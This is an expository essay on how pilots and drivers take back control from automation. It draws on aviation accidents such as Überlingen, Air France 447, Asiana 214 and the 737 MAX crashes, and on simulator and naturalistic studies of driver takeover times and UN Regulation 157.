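| 2 min 30 s | A visual conflict alert would normally appear on the controller's screens, but maintenance has disabled it | The controller does not know that the alert is missing. The Tupolev crew are discussing an aircraft on their traffic display |
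| 50 s | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits | Both crews know of a possible conflict |
| 43 s | | The controller notices the conflict and begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 s | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb | The Tupolev's pilot starts down, and the Boeing's follows about two seconds later |
| 32 s | An audible alert sounds once in Zurich | Nobody in the control room hears it |
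| 29 s | | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 20 s | The controller's radar could first show the Boeing descending | The controller believes he has solved the problem |
| 13 s | | The Boeing's crew report a TCAS descent, but another aircraft's call overlaps and the controller misses it |
| 8 s | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster | Its copilot says "It says 'climb'!", but the descent continues |

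All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. According to the BFU, the controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not issued its own instructions. The TCAS instructions would also have prevented it if both crews had followed them.

The Tupolev's captain had only seconds to choose between the controller's instruction and the one from TCAS. The controller had spoken urgently and mentioned the other aircraft, and the captain may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other crew the opposite instruction. His copilot questioned the descent but had no official role on that flight. BFU found the rules for such conflicts incomplete and partly contradictory. People on each aircraft saw the other one, but at night nobody can judge the distance of a light approaching at 365 metres per second until the last few seconds.

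The controller was working alone at two radar screens while his colleague rested, a night-time practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was also handling a late arrival at another airport. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system, and the backup was faulty. Controllers in Karlsruhe rang three times in the last 48 seconds, but he did not answer.

For the last 36 seconds, the controller was still responsible for separating the aircraft but did not know that the Boeing was descending. BFU doubted that he could have found a safe instruction even if he had noticed. The missing visual alert would have given him almost two more minutes. The Tupolev's crew, by contrast, had heard both instructions and could follow either.

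The obvious remedy was to decide in advance which instruction pilots should follow. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports the position of Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, that a TCAS instruction takes precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. The International Civil Aviation Organization had amended its procedures in 2003 to tell pilots to follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it. Airbus later developed an autopilot that flies the TCAS manoeuvre itself, first certified on the A380 in 2009. This design matches Bainbridge's rule that failures developing within seconds need an automatic response.

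### Air France 447 and the stall warning that stopped

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from air pressure. The autopilot disconnected, and the two copilots had to fly by hand. The captain had left for a rest about eight minutes earlier.

The pilots had to avoid a stall, in which the wings meet the oncoming air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover from a stall, pilots lower the nose to reduce this angle, called the angle of attack. At cruising altitude, the A330 normally flies only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off its stall warning.

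French investigators reconstructed the flight in BEA's *Final Report* (2012).

| Time left | Equipment | People |
|---|---|---|
| 4 min 23 s | Autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect. No message names unreliable airspeed as the cause | The pilot flying takes control and raises the nose |
| 4 min 18 s | The stall warning sounds briefly | The other pilot asks, "What is that?" |
| 4 min 12 s | | The other pilot says, "We've lost the speeds" |
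| 3 min 52 s | The left-hand airspeed becomes valid again, at 223 knots | The other pilot has asked for a descent, but the aircraft is still climbing |
| 3 min 37 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously | The pilot flying applies full power and raises the nose further |
| 2 min 46 s | All recorded airspeeds become invalid, and the stall warning stops after 54 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit |
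| About 2 min 10 s | Airspeeds become valid and the stall warning resumes | The pilot flying has begun to lower the nose |

The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. BEA attributed the first abrupt movements of the controls to startle, a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and the unfamiliar way the aircraft handled after the failure. Startle is a weaker explanation for why the pilot kept the nose up. He may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he mistakenly tried to extend the speedbrakes. The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, had also disappeared, then reappeared directing him to climb.

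The computers had enough information to give the crew more help. They had compared the airspeeds, detected a pattern typical of blocked probes and switched to a mode with fewer protections. The crew received messages about the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but none named the cause. An alarm for departing from the set altitude also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began.

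The stall warning depended on airspeed. If all three airspeed measurements fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings, because the sensors need enough airflow to work properly. This prevented false alarms, but it also silenced the warning when the aircraft was deep in a real stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the airspeeds became valid and the warning came back, so the right action appeared to trigger the alarm. BEA thought the repeated starts and stops had confused the captain's analysis. They may not have changed the outcome, because the aircraft was probably beyond recovery by the time he returned.

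The crew therefore had perhaps a minute to prevent the loss of control, much longer than a driver usually gets. They could have survived fairly simply by holding the aircraft's normal attitude and power until the probes cleared. The left-hand airspeed was wrong for only 29 seconds. Other crews who had lost airspeed in cruise had not carried out the emergency procedure either, and those who heard stall warnings had mostly considered them irrelevant, yet those crews' aircraft stayed within safe limits. This makes it hard to dismiss the Air France crew as unusually poor at diagnosis, but it does not explain their prolonged climb.

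The industry already knew about the problem with the probes. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, modifications to the aircraft had begun two days before the crash, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had decided not to require them.

### Asiana 214 and the idle engines

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in daylight with working instruments. The pilot flying was new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle.

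This put the autothrottle into "hold", which leaves the throttles where the pilot set them. The pilot expected the autothrottle to keep controlling the speed, a case of the mode confusion described earlier. The target speed for the approach was 137 knots. Most of the figures below are preliminary ones that Deborah Hersman, then chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), released soon after the crash.

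| Time left | Equipment | People |
|---|---|---|
| 82 s | The autopilot goes off at about 1,600 feet, and the autothrottle switches to hold | Nobody notices the new mode |
| 34 s | At 500 feet, the speed is about 134 knots and falling, with the engines idling | Nobody makes the required 500-foot check aloud |
| 16 s | At 200 feet, the speed is 118 knots | The crew are becoming aware that they are too low and slow |
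| About 8 s | The speed is about 110 knots | The instructor says "speed" and applies power |

The aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

The pilot asked for the flight directors to be off, and the crew turned each one off, but the two were never off at the same time. If they had been, the NTSB explained, the autothrottle would have changed to a mode that controlled speed. That might have prevented the accident. Pilots had an informal habit of turning both off and then one back on, which Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention.

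The crew could have abandoned the landing at 500 feet, when the approach already failed the airline's criteria and they had more than half a minute left. They did not need to understand the autothrottle to do this, because their instruments showed the airspeed. They could still have prevented the accident until the last few seconds, when the engines no longer had time to build up enough power. The NTSB cited both poor monitoring and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately.

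When Air France 447 lost its automatic control, a loud alarm alerted the crew, who then had to work out why it had happened. Asiana 214 lost its automatic control quietly, so the crew had to notice the loss themselves. An alarm that alerted the Asiana crew would not have solved the problem on Air France 447, where the crew already had one.

### MCAS and the four-second pilot

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to raise its nose at high angles of attack. Boeing added MCAS, software that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, the software pushed the nose down for up to about nine seconds. Pilots could reverse this with a trim switch on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five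 seconds after they released the switch.

After Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, its automatic trim system, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then gave control to the first officer without explaining how much he had been trimming. The first officer trimmed less, and about a minute later the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before and landed safely after switching off the electric trim.

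Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its crew knew more than the crew in the first crash, because Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had since told airlines to use the trim cut-off switches. The timeline comes from the preliminary report by Ethiopia's investigators.

| Time left | Equipment | People |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 min | The two sensors disagree by 59 degrees, and a false stall warning shakes the captain's control column | The crew begin to deal with conflicting instruments |
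| 3 min 43 s | MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds | The captain pulls back and then trims part of the movement out |
| 3 min 23 s | MCAS acts again | The captain trims again |
| 3 min 8 s | | The first officer suggests cutting off the electric trim, and the captain agrees |
| 1 min 57 s | Air loads on the tail make it hard to move by hand | The first officer cannot trim with the manual wheel |
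| 32 s | The electric trim is working again | The pilots trim up briefly |
| 23 s | MCAS acts for about five seconds | The crew cannot stop the dive |

The engines had stayed at take-off power, so the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to turn the wheel. American and French investigators later complained that Ethiopia's final report gave this too little weight. Leaving the power that high was a mistake with serious consequences, but the crew made it while handling a false stall warning, unreliable airspeed readings and an aircraft that kept diving. The section on partial automation discusses how blame falls on operators.

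When Boeing certified the aircraft, it expected pilots to recognise and counter an unwanted movement of the tail quickly. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report gives the assumption in federal guidance as four seconds. It also describes a simulator session in 2012 in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. At its usual rate of about 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the tail

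*4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees*

in four seconds, but its full 2.5 degrees in a little over nine. A pilot who took ten seconds would therefore have to undo more than twice as much movement.

How far the real crews fell short of this assumption depends on which response is counted. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain was already pulling on the column when he started trimming, about 12 seconds after MCAS first acted. The crew agreed to cut off the trim at about 35 seconds. Timing only the first movement of the controls would give a short response time, although pulling on the column alone did not remove the cause.

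The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes the alarms that shook, clacked and lit up around the pilots. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB objected to how Boeing and the FAA had treated such conditions. It said FAA guidance let manufacturers assume how pilots would respond without clearly telling them to consider several alerts at once. Aerospace America reported that during the original certification, Boeing had not tested MCAS failures with all the resulting alerts.

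A pilot might well counter a single fault in four seconds if nothing else is wrong, but may need much longer when the fault occurs alongside a false stall warning. The Daily Herald reported a call for tests with ordinary airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to check whether it had approved other aircraft on similar assumptions.

The Lion Air crew came closest to being in a grey zone throughout the emergency, because they were responsible for countering a system that the manual did not mention. Although the previous day's safe landing shows that they had the means to save the aircraft, it does not show that Boeing could count on every crew to find those means.

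### Which flying skills fade

After accidents like these, critics often say that pilots have forgotten how to fly. Stephen Casner and three colleagues tested that claim in a 2014 paper on retained flying skill. They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation.

The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even though they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who more often thought about unrelated things while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

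Bainbridge expected both physical control and knowledge to deteriorate, but in this experiment hand control deteriorated less than knowledge, possibly because pilots learn it thoroughly early on, while automation takes over navigation and diagnosis on almost every flight. The link with mind-wandering fits that explanation but does not prove it, since less able pilots might also be less attentive.

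Asiana 214 and the MAX crashes fit the finding fairly well, because much of the crews' difficulty was in noticing and diagnosing the problem. Air France 447 fits it only partly. The crew failed to diagnose the problem, but the first control inputs were also far too large. Casner's pilots had retained a skill they had already learned, whereas BEA found that airline pilots had almost no experience of flying by hand at cruising altitude. More landings by hand would have done little to prepare them for that.

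### What changed in training and design

The standard response to a stall warning once emphasised full power and losing as little height as possible. In 2010 the major manufacturers agreed on a procedure that puts lowering the nose first. In 2013 the FAA told US airlines to train pilots in full stalls and in recovery from extreme attitudes, and gave them until 2019 to comply. Since December 2019, EASA has also required new airline pilots to practise these recoveries in a real aircraft.

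This training fills a clear gap, but it may not prepare pilots for surprise. In a 2013 study, Casner and two colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots responded well to a stall or an engine failure when it appeared as it did in their regular training. When the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were slower and more varied. BEA had already complained that pilots in simulator exercises know roughly which failure is coming. Airlines can vary the timing and combine failures, but a pilot in a simulator still knows that something will probably go wrong.

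In January 2013 the FAA also advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions were suitable, and in 2022 it published fuller guidance on managing the flight path. Flying by hand should help pilots with manual control. Casner's results suggest that pilots should also switch off the map from time to time, work out their position and plan the next step themselves, preferably in a simulator.

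Boeing changed MCAS before the MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020. The new version compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. These changes make failures less frequent and give pilots more time to respond, so they probably do more than training alone would. The FAA also required simulator training, and regulators tested the revised procedures with airline pilots from several countries.

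The assumptions about pilots have been slower to change. In 2020 Congress required new airliners to have an alerting system that helps crews rank warnings, but it later exempted the remaining versions of the MAX in return for other safety improvements. Better ranking would help with the overload the NTSB described, but manufacturers would still need tests to find out how long an ordinary pilot takes to understand an unfamiliar combination of failures.

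### The safety record

These accidents killed 648 people, but defenders of automation point out that such crashes are rare. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying was one in 13.7 million boardings worldwide in 2018 to 2022, compared with one in 350,000 in 1968 to 1977. The risk was about 39 times lower in the later period, even though that period includes both MAX crashes.

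The improvement is strong evidence against the idea that automation has made flying more dangerous overall, although other improvements also contributed, as Strauch noted of the American record. Accident figures also leave out the failures that pilots corrected. A working group of the FAA and the industry reported in 2013 that pilots dealt with some equipment malfunction on about a fifth of normal flights. Most of these malfunctions were probably minor, but because the safety record depends partly on pilots correcting them, it does not show how safe the same aircraft would be with fewer pilots.

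### Fewer pilots at the controls

Aircraft makers and airlines have proposed that on long flights, two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one would fly alone in cruise while the other rested. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on such a plan for the A350. It could reduce the number of pilots on flights that now carry three or four.

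EASA's position in 2026 appears to rest on a study by a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which EASA published in June 2025. The group concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that flights with one pilot at the controls were as safe as flights with two. Its concerns included that a lone pilot might fall ill or asleep, that no colleague would be there to catch errors, and that a pilot who had just woken up would be groggy. EASA has shifted its attention to cockpit technology that could first be proven with two pilots. European rules still require two pilots for large airliners, although one may leave the controls briefly.

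Air France 447 gives a rough idea of how long it takes to call someone back. The captain returned about 52 seconds after his colleague first called him, and he still had to work out what was happening. Two pilots were at the controls throughout, so having a second pilot there does not guarantee a safe outcome. At Überlingen, the Boeing's copilot was in the lavatory when the traffic warning came, and the captain began the correct descent alone. The controller on the ground fared much worse because he faced several problems at once, alone, while his colleague rested elsewhere.

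A new cockpit would therefore have to detect that the lone pilot was in trouble and keep the aircraft safe until the other pilot had woken, reached the seat and understood the situation. If that took five minutes, the automation would have to handle by itself any failure that could destroy the aircraft within that time.

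## How long a driver needs to take back control, 2012 to 2026

A driver who has been looking away from the road in an automated car has the same problem as the resting pilot, but has seconds instead of minutes to get ready. In late 2012, Google began lending employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, and the volunteers used them to commute. Google told them to watch the road the whole time and said a camera would record them. One man turned round at 65 mph to look for a laptop on the back seat so he could charge his phone. Others put on make-up, and one fell asleep.

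John Krafcik, who later ran the project under its new name, Waymo, said in 2017 that within days of seeing the sleeping driver, the company gave up on features that relied on a handover. He explained that people who had stopped paying attention lost track of their surroundings and found it hard to take over.

Google's commuters had to watch the road, as Level 2 drivers do. The trial was therefore good evidence that people stop watching, but it did not test how well they respond to a warning. At Level 3, where drivers may look away, safety depends partly on how long they need to take back control after a takeover request.

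### Five seconds or seven

In *Take over! How long does it take to get the driver back*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put drivers in a moving-base simulator in Munich and gave them a tablet computer to use while the car drove at 120 km/h. The car then signalled them to take over five or seven seconds before it would reach an obstacle.

| Warning | Average time to first deliberate steering or braking | Time left to avoid the obstacle |
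|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
| 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |

Gold and colleagues found that drivers given two more seconds of warning took 0.8 seconds longer to act, which left them only 1.2 more seconds to manoeuvre. Drivers with the shorter warning decided and reacted faster, but their actions were generally worse, so a short takeover time can be a sign of danger.

Later experiments often gave drivers seven seconds to take back control, although Gold and colleagues had found that drivers' situation awareness was still low with that much warning. At 120 km/h a car covers 233 metres in seven seconds, so it has to recognise a blocked lane from at least that far away to give that much warning.

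### What counts as taking over

The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the time from the request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* notes that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some measure to the point when the driver is physically ready, for example with hands back on the wheel. Others measure to the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent of the way. Gold and colleagues used the second definition.

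The two times depend on different things. In two of the experiments in the review, drivers became physically ready about equally fast in different situations, probably because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. A test that stops timing when the driver's hands reach the wheel may therefore give the same result for an easy takeover and a hard one.

After making a first deliberate input, a driver may still not understand the traffic or have the car under steady control. In a simulator study published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds had the automation switch off either at regular intervals or when drivers had looked away from the road for too long. In both conditions, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. When the automation switched off because they had looked away, their eyes also kept moving erratically for some time. Drivers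 who could predict the switch-off because it came at regular intervals looked at the road ahead more consistently.

The result shows that drivers are still recovering long after the usual measurement ends. If a second hazard appeared during those 35 to 40 seconds, the driver would have formally taken over but would be driving worse than usual. This does not mean that drivers need at least that much warning to be safe. A car can wander slightly within its lane for half a minute without hitting anything, and drivers in other experiments avoided obstacles much sooner.

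### Takeovers without a deadline

Most early experiments put an obstacle in the road, but on a real journey many handovers would be routine, such as when a car approaches its motorway exit. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied routine handovers with 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph. The drivers either monitored the car or read a newspaper, then resumed control when the car prompted them, with no consequences for being slow.

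Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control. When they were reading a newspaper, they were slower on average and their times varied more. But the longest time came from a drive without the newspaper, according to Jalopnik's *What You Can Do In The 26 Seconds It Takes To Regain*, which gives a range of 3.17 to 20.99 seconds for drivers who were reading. Distraction probably doesn't explain the 25.7 seconds, so that driver may have seen no reason to hurry.

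In one respect, the experiment probably understates how long routine handovers take. Requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The drivers had therefore not been away from the driving task for long and knew that another request was coming, neither of which is true of a driver who has been reading for an hour.

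Eriksson and Stanton also compared their results with earlier ones. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that drivers without time pressure typically took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to take back control than drivers under pressure, depending on what else they were doing. Eriksson warned that manufacturers who used emergency times for routine handovers would rush drivers, who might then swerve or brake hard for no reason and endanger surrounding traffic.

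### What makes takeovers slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from a request to take over, or from the event itself if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

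The most reliable comparisons come from within single studies, where only one thing changed.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long instead of short time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
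| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, nearby traffic, and sound or vibration rest on five or fewer studies each.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, in which each condition multiplies the takeover time. An urgent takeover from a Level 3 car, with an audible request and a driver looking at a fixed screen, takes 2.15 seconds in the model. Holding the device multiplies that by exp(0.231), or 1.26, and a situation without urgency multiplies it by exp(0.466), or 1.59. A driver with a phone in hand and no urgent danger would then take

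*2.15 × 1.26 × 1.59 ≈ 4.3 seconds*

Holding a phone probably matters so much because the driver has to put it down before steering. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not hold devices if a takeover might be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead. They also suggest that designers spend less effort on new kinds of warning and more on driver training and longer-range sensors.

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even though several studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may take over promptly out of caution. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that takeover times reflect drivers' motivation to act quickly as well as their ability to do so.

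Results still conflict on some of the other influences. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, a later analysis of 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with shorter takeover times, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Results on conversation also conflict. In *Steering through Time* (2026), drivers took longest to resume control when they were talking and a pedestrian appeared unexpectedly. *When Context Dominates*, which used the same kinds of task and event, found that neither conversation nor a memory task significantly changed how long drivers took to carry out the takeover. Talking may delay the start of a response without slowing the movements that follow, but differences in how researchers time a takeover could also explain the conflicting results.

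Nearly all of the 129 studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. In reports from four manufacturers testing automated cars on public roads, test drivers took back control in an average of 1.14 seconds over 1,143 takeovers, less than half the figure from the experiments. Test drivers are trained and paid to watch the road, so their average is probably a poor guide to how quickly owners of Level 3 cars would take over.

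### Why drivers with more time take longer

Evidence-accumulation models can explain why drivers in Munich waited 0.8 seconds longer when they had two more seconds to take over, which a fixed reaction time cannot. In these models, signs that action is necessary, such as an obstacle growing larger in view, add to a running total, and the driver acts when the total reaches a threshold. Urgent situations supply evidence faster, so drivers reach the threshold sooner. Because the evidence is noisy, the same driver's response time varies even in the same situation.

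One measure of how fast an obstacle grows in view is looming, the closing speed divided by the remaining gap. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at constant speed, adding up the looming from the moment of the request gives a simple rule for when the driver acts:

*t = T × (1 − exp(−A))*

*T* is the time budget and *A* is the driver's threshold. The rule omits noise. With a threshold of 0.54, it gives 2.1 seconds for a five-second budget and 2.9 seconds for a seven-second one, almost exactly the averages Gold and colleagues measured.

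Matching two averages with one adjustable number is weak evidence for the rule, which predicts other results poorly. A 2024 experiment in the review of time budgets measured average takeover times of 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget and 3.08 seconds with a fifteen-second one, while the rule predicts 1.3 and 6.3 seconds. With the three-second budget, drivers cannot respond as fast as the rule predicts because they need time to move their hands and feet. With the longer budget, they act sooner than it predicts, presumably because the request itself is strong evidence that they need to act and they do not wait until the obstacle looks large. Fuller models include both influences.

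Data from real traffic support the general idea. In 2016 Gustav Markkula and colleagues analysed recordings of rear-end crashes and near-crashes. How soon drivers braked depended on how quickly the vehicle ahead grew in their view, and a fixed reaction time did not describe their braking well. In a 2019 review of takeover research, Anthony McDonald and colleagues judged evidence accumulation the most promising basis for modelling takeovers too.

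The models may also explain why a failure without a warning is so dangerous. In them, a driver who is looking at a screen and gets no request to take over accumulates almost no evidence, however urgent the situation on the road is.

### Why averages mislead

Takeover times have a long tail. Nobody can respond in less than a fraction of a second, but some people take many times longer than average. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a normal curve, has this shape. Suppose that takeover times in some car have a median of 6 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The share of takeovers longer than 10 seconds is the share of a normal curve that lies above

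*(ln 10 − ln 6) / 0.5 ≈ 1.02*

standard deviations, or about 15 per cent. The average in this invented example is 6.8 seconds, so a designer who allowed 10 seconds might think that there was plenty to spare.

| Time allowed | Takeovers that take longer |
|---|---|
| 7 s | 38% |
| 10 s | 15% |
| 15 s | 3% |
| 20 s | 0.8% |

Each extra second helps less than the one before. Even 20 seconds would be too short for one takeover in 125, and a fleet of cars might make thousands of takeover requests a day.

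Real drivers hurry when they see danger, so a distribution measured without time pressure overstates how many would miss an urgent deadline. But other features of the research understate how many drivers respond very late or never. Zhang and colleagues point out that the reported averages usually leave out drivers who never responded. An experiment with a few dozen alert volunteers is also unlikely to include someone who has fallen deeply asleep, and that driver may not respond within any of the times measured. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their results cannot show what time budget would be safe.

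Giving every driver a longer time budget also has a drawback, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in their review *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, propose a budget that adapts to the driver. It would lengthen the warning only for those who need it, but it would need good predictions for those drivers, who are the hardest to predict. In the experiments that the review compares, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds for the manoeuvre after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The review treats this buffer as something to test separately, and judges it by how close the car comes to a collision, how hard the driver brakes and steers, and whether the driver felt that there was enough time.

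### Takeovers on real roads

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled a dataset, ADAS-TO, to study what drivers do in their own cars on ordinary journeys, which simulators cannot show. It contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, each with video and vehicle data from ten seconds before the assistance disengaged to ten seconds after. The cars had Level 2 assistance, so most of these drivers took over without any request.

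Many takeovers are part of ordinary driving, such as when someone brakes for a red light that the system cannot handle. Excluding these, and takeovers during turns and lane changes, left 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6 per cent of those where the driver braked or steered, the driver started to do so before the assistance disengaged, though typically only 0.08 seconds before. The order depends partly on how each car's software responds to the pedals and wheel.

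In 2,031 of these events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the time until impact if neither vehicle changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of the events, it fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou estimated that half of the closing conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds and roughly a quarter lasted longer than five.

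It would be easy to conclude that handing control to the driver made these situations more dangerous, but the figures do not show that. Drivers tend to step in because a gap is closing, so a takeover often comes in the middle of a deteriorating situation. Braking also takes time to reverse it. For as long as the gap is closing,

*change in time to collision per second = −1 + gap × relative deceleration / closing speed²*

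Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is three seconds. The driver brakes, reducing the closing speed by 2 metres per second every second. The time to collision still falls at first, by 0.4 seconds per second, compared with a full second per second if the driver did nothing. If the driver keeps braking at that rate, the time to collision falls to about 2.2 seconds after 2.8 seconds of braking and then rises, and the car never gets closer than 5 metres. A correct and helpful response can therefore produce the pattern that Wang and Zhou counted. To show that takeovers cause danger, researchers would have to know what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened, and they cannot learn that from the recordings.

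Some of the data suggest that the assistance was the source of the trouble. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 of the most critical cases and found 323 in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the vehicle was visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded data. They also used drivers' braking after takeovers to model how a person would have followed the vehicle ahead, and compared this with what the assistance did before the takeovers. Drivers were more likely to step in when the looming (how quickly the vehicle ahead grew in their view) exceeded what the model predicted. This fits the idea that drivers watch for a car that is slower to brake than they would be, although including this difference improved predictions of takeovers only slightly.

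The sample is not representative of drivers in general. The recordings come from openpilot, driver-assistance software that enthusiasts install in their own cars. It either drove the car or recorded while the manufacturer's system drove. The researchers made some of the recordings around Tampa, Florida, and volunteers contributed the rest, mostly in North America. Some drivers supplied far more recordings than others. People who install such software probably know more than most about what it can do, so ordinary owners may take back control later. Sorting the clips also required judgement. When the team relabelled 325 of them without seeing the first labels, the two sets of labels agreed 79 per cent of the time.

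In Level 3 driving, the danger often peaks after the driver has taken over. An automatic braking system that switched off as soon as the driver touched a pedal would therefore often be off when the danger was greatest.

### What Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, was the first set of international technical rules for Level 3 cars. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and do not allow pedestrians or cyclists. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but an amendment in force since January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

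The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. Its rules give the following sequence:

1. If the system knows in advance that it will reach its limits, for example at the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to stop the car before then if the driver does nothing. If something unexpected happens, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.
2. The system keeps driving while it waits. It must make the warning stronger after four seconds at the latest.
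3. If the driver has not taken over, the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. It may not do so until at least ten seconds after the demand began, unless the car or the system has a severe fault.
4. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or steer without waiting for the driver. It must also check that the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and use signs such as eye movements and blinking to check that the driver is responsive enough to take over.

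At 60 km/h, a car that holds its speed for ten seconds after a takeover demand and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared travels about 200 metres before it stops. At 130 km/h it travels about 520 metres. A map can show a motorway exit that far ahead, but the car's sensors are unlikely to detect a lost tyre at that distance. Drivers therefore cannot be relied on to avoid sudden obstacles, and the regulation makes the system responsible for avoiding them.

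In the invented distribution, 15 per cent of drivers would still not have responded after ten seconds. They might crash in a car that depends on the driver, but under Regulation 157 their car would begin to slow down with its hazard lights on. The remaining risk comes from stopping in a motorway lane, where following traffic may not expect it, and from failures that the system does not detect.

### The dispute over Level 3

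Supporters of Level 3 argue that people can do what it requires of them. Decades of research show that people are bad at watching a reliable machine, but most can put down a newspaper when an alarm sounds. The car also has to keep driving while they get ready to take over, which gives them time that drivers of Level 2 cars often lack. Manufacturers introduced the technology in slow motorway traffic, where a stop is relatively harmless.

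The first objection is that drivers will not stay ready to take over. In 2017 Bloomberg reported that Ford had found its engineers dozing off in test cars, even after it added alarms and a second engineer to watch the first. Ford decided at the time to skip Level 3. Like Google's commuters, those engineers were supposed to be watching the road, so their sleepiness is more direct evidence against Level 2, but a Level 3 driver has even less reason to stay awake. Cameras can detect closed eyes, and the car can then wake the driver or stop, but someone who has just woken up may drive poorly for some time.

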